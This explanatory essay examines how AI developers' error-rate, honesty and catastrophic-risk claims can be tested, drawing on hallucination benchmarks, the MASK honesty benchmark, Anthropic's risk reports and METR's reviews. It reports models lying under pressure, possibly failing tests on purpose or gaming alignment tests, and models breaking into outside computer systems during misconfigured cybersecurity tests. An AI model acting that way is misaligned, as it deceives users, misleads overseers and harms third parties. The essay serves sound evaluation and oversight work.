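Error-free results can't confirm a safety claim, however many there are. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI added this caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the technical document it publishes with a model: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

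A claim that errors are rarer than a stated figure is also easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose a company claims that 1% of its answers are wrong in ordinary use, and a researcher grades the answers to 200 typical questions:

- If eight answers are wrong, the claim is in trouble. A tool with a true rate of 1% would do that badly in only about one test in a thousand.
- If one answer is wrong, the claim appears to hold. But a tool with a true rate of 2%, twice the claimed figure, would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

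The example assumes that the researcher knows what typical questions look like and defines an error as the company does. But outside tests often use a different mix of questions and a different definition of error from the company's.

### One model, two very different rates

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, shows how large the difference can be. Aigazine, a technology news site, reported the factuality figures from OpenAI's system card. Fan and colleagues tested the same model in *HalluHard*, using its reasoning mode and web search.

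| Measurement of GPT-5.2 | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, incorrect claims | Prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations | 0.8% of claims |
| OpenAI, answers with a major error | The same | 5.8% of answers |
| *HalluHard*, law | Difficult questions with two follow-ups | 35.6% of claims |
| *HalluHard*, medicine | Difficult questions with two follow-ups | 48.8% of claims |
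| *HalluHard*, research papers | Difficult questions with two follow-ups | 52.6% of claims |

The legal figure is more than 40 times OpenAI's rate of incorrect claims, although both are shares of claims. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of an error. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not support it, even if the claim was true. OpenAI's grader, a model with web access, checked for factual errors. The difference matters most for the questions about research papers, where most of the faulty claims cited a real paper that did not support them.

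The questions also differed, since everyday conversations include many easy requests, while *HalluHard* consists of hard questions and follow-ups. Mistakes by OpenAI's grader are a less likely explanation, because even if the grader had missed half of the incorrect claims, the true rate would have been only 1.6%.

The outside result therefore does not refute OpenAI's figure, but it would refute a claim that GPT-5.2 rarely makes unsupported statements about difficult legal questions. Researchers could find out how much each difference matters by grading one set of answers under both definitions.

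OpenAI's own documentation contains different figures for the same model, so an advertisement could quote 0.8% and a critic 10.9%. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that quotes Mashable, gives the model an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which falls when web browsing is on.

OpenAI's 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is even harder to compare with the model's three failures in ten on First Proof's mathematics problems, because one flaw can invalidate a long proof.

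A developer's choice of settings can also make its figures look better. Fortune (2026) quoted a disclaimer in the Astra announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before answering. The best result from several settings partly reflects luck. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each one on 400 questions. The lowest of the five results will average about 8.3%, but a customer who uses the default setting should expect 10%.

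Even a fair measurement applies only to the version of the product that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement of Fable 5.1 on November 9, about ten weeks after that model's release. Researchers who started testing Fable 5.1 at its launch and took three months to grade and publish their results would have described a model that had already been replaced. Such results can still show that an advertisement for the old version was false, but they don't show that the new version has the same fault.

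### Better than a rival?

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Such comparisons are easier to test in one respect, because hard questions and strict graders affect both models. OpenAI also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. Making both claims is useful because a developer can easily improve either result by worsening the other.

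A model's ranking can differ between hallucination tests. CodingFleet, an AI vendor, compared scores on two outside tests. On Vectara's test, which checks whether a summary sticks to the document supplied, Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 12.0%, worse than GPT-5.5's 9.3%. On AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge without any documents, Opus 4.7 had the second-highest index score of the models compared. Vectara's test is more relevant to a law firm that mainly wants summaries of its own files.

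Researchers also need to know whether the tools fail on the same questions. Suppose two tools answer the same 200 questions, and the first gets 30 wrong and the second 42:

| Both wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the tools are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 18 | About 2% |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | About 13% |

The error rates are the same in both rows, but only the first row is fairly strong evidence that one tool is better. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the two totals.

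In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmarks for language models measure what they are supposed to measure. They screened 46,114 articles from six major conferences and other venues, then studied 445 benchmark articles in detail. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Differences reported without these checks may still be real, but readers have less reason to believe them.

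The review focuses more on validity, meaning whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. In 27% of the benchmarks, at least part of the sample was chosen for convenience, and many benchmarks relied on contested or unclear definitions. A test of "legal reliability" built from bar exam questions might give the same score every time and still omit most of what lawyers do. To support a claim about ordinary legal work, its makers would have to show that the score predicts errors in that work.

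### Which safeguard deserves the credit?

Vendors often attribute a lower error rate to a feature such as retrieval or a citation checker. To test this, researchers have to compare the product with and without the feature while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a vendor adds a citation checker and a better language model in the same month, and the error rate falls from 20% to 12%. A full test might give these results:

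| Error rate | No citation checker | Citation checker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 17% |
| New model | 13% | 12% |

The checker reduces the error rate by three points with the old model and by one point with the new one, so most of the eight-point drop comes from the change of model. A vendor could still advertise the checker alongside the full eight-point drop.

Customers usually can't switch off the safeguards in a legal research product, so outsiders usually can't compare its error rates with and without them. Stanford's comparison of Westlaw with GPT-4 couldn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may also have differed in their models and instructions. Fan and colleagues could turn web search on and off, and found that it helped Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions but not GPT-5.2. Anyone claiming that "search reduces hallucinations" should therefore specify the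 model and the task.

Safeguards can also change which model a test measures. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 8% of the tasks instead, mostly science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers, so its score combines results from both models. Replacing 8% of the answers can't move the overall score by more than eight points.

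Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first is closer to what a customer gets. The second shows how much performance is lost to the safeguards. The loss was large in some fields, since Vals reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Neither score measures how much harm the safeguards prevent, which would require testing dangerous requests with and without them.

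### Wrong or dishonest?

A model can make a false statement because it lacks the right information or despite having it. Ordinary error rates count both. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company.

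The researchers define lying as making a statement S that differs from a belief B, with the intent that someone accept S as true. They avoid the argument over whether models really believe things by treating a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a task that creates a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement or grant proposal.
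2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. A second model identifies the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions with each other and with the truth.

One of their facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The table shows how the scheme would classify some invented answers.

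| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Accurate | Honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | Accurate | Lie |
| 8% | 8% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| 8% | 11.4% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| 11.4% | Avoids giving a figure | Accurate | Evasive |

In the fourth row, the model's statement under pressure is true, but it counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's stated belief. An ordinary test of that statement would mark it correct.

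Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, 500 of which they kept private. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the models they show was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but at least 27 points of that came from cases where it was evasive or had no consistent belief.

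The researchers then compared 27 models by the amount of computing used to train them. Models trained with more computing tended to be more accurate but less honest. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.87 between computing and accuracy and −0.60 between computing and honesty.

The negative figure does not show that scale makes models dishonest, because the models came from five families with different training. The models that follow instructions best may also be the most likely to write what a misleading task requires. The benchmark also infers intent to mislead from the situation, without checking for it. A model that drafts a false press statement may deceive the public without deceiving the user who requested it. Automated scoring matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples.

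*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the MASK benchmark. Several could arise in professional work, including pressure to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or defend an earlier false answer. For example, a legal tool might correctly give a deadline as 60 days when asked directly, but write 30 when a lawyer asks it to finish a draft that says 30. MASK would not detect a tool that misled the lawyer by leaving out information, because it counts only false statements.

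Developers had reason to prefer accuracy tests as evidence of honesty. *Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ren, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing used in training. The paper calls it "safetywashing" when a developer presents an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. For example, very large models do well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but Ren and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects greater knowledge.

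A safety score that correlates with ability can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong drug doses, patients benefit whatever the cause. But the lower error rate is weak evidence that the model would give truthful answers when it had a reason not to.

Some developers now report error rates and honesty separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one test for wrong answers, another for questions with false premises, and MASK, which tests honesty under pressure. In the first test, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and "unsure" on 55.2%. Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

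### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

The hardest safety claims to check concern a whole system. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating to "low" for models up to July 15, though the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

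Anthropic bases the August rating on eight claims. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of evidence that could test them.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Models probably lack strong hidden abilities | Tests that make it hard for a model to fail on purpose |
| Known misalignment will cause little harm | Complete records of incidents and their severity |
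| Severe misalignment in all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Audits of training, and trials on models deliberately made misaligned |
| Misalignment that appears only in some contexts will cause little harm | Searches across many unusual situations |
| Safeguards would probably stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Planted misbehaviour, to see how much the monitoring catches |
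| Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop a model that is misaligned throughout | The same test, with a model that actively tries to avoid detection |
| The analysis covers enough of the possible threats | Outside experts looking for missing ones |
| The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Security tests and records of who can alter the model |

Measuring how often a model answers ordinary questions wrongly tests almost none of the safety claim. The claim's wording also leaves much room for interpretation. On one reasonable reading, "very unlikely" to be misaligned throughout means a 1% chance, and "somewhat likely" to be caught by the safeguards means 70%. The chance that a model is misaligned throughout and escapes the safeguards is then 0.3% (1% × 30%). On another reasonable reading, the phrases mean 5% and 55%, and the chance is 2.25% (5% × 45%), more than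 seven times as high.

In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change METR's conclusions.

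METR had more access in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and let the reviewers interview staff. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR (2026).

In October, the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

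A reader can consistently accept the rating and reject much of the argument for it, but a rating that relies on limited ability becomes less secure with each stronger model. A model that often fails at long, difficult tasks is less likely to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed, so a high error rate on such tasks supports METR's reason for agreeing with the rating. When the error rate falls, customers get a better product, but the developer loses some of its evidence that the model could not do serious harm.

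Anthropic acknowledges several of the same weaknesses in its own report. It says that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The dispute is therefore largely about how much confidence the remaining evidence supports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company's candour but complained that it conceded objections without changing its conclusions.

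Anthropic has kept the rating for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared in September, before METR's review, and refers to the August report. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk remained low, but described the company's risk assessments as "a function of vibes". When the numbers rise, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

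When an evaluator gets more access, readers may not be able to see the evidence behind its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how it weighed the evidence.

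That assessment also shows why a threshold needs precise measurement. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate for October was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

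Outside criticism can change a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared revisions. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. Cotra adds that models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests.

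### Are ordinary errors a guide to rare ones?

One argument for using everyday error rates as safety evidence is that they test the developer as well as the product. A company that defines its errors clearly, publishes unflattering results and corrects mistakes probably has better quality control than one that does none of these. Outsiders can check those habits on ordinary errors, but they usually can't check a claim about catastrophic risk.

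A failed check should change a buyer's opinion more than a passed one. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer reports its results carefully. Careful developers' figures pass an outside check 90% of the time, and careless developers' figures pass 50% of the time. The chance that the developer is careful then rises to 64% if its figures pass and drops to 17% if they fail.

The opposing argument is that rare or deliberate failures may have little to do with ordinary mistakes. For example, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which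 it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The first search gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last gives one per 120 million. Neither rate is a good estimate of the danger, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such an incident. A test of 200 legal questions would almost certainly have found no such incident. It could have measured how often the models misread a case, but not what they would do if they found an unexpected route into someone else's computer.

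The episode is also mixed evidence of Anthropic's candour. The company disclosed the incidents and notified the organisations affected. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then walked the statement back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

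Everyday error rates are more useful for deciding whether to distrust a developer than for estimating the risk of a rare failure. If outside testing contradicts a company's hallucination figure, a buyer has good reason to doubt its claims that are harder to test. Testing that confirms the figure offers much less reassurance, since even a careful company can miss a rare failure. Anthropic, for example, found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.
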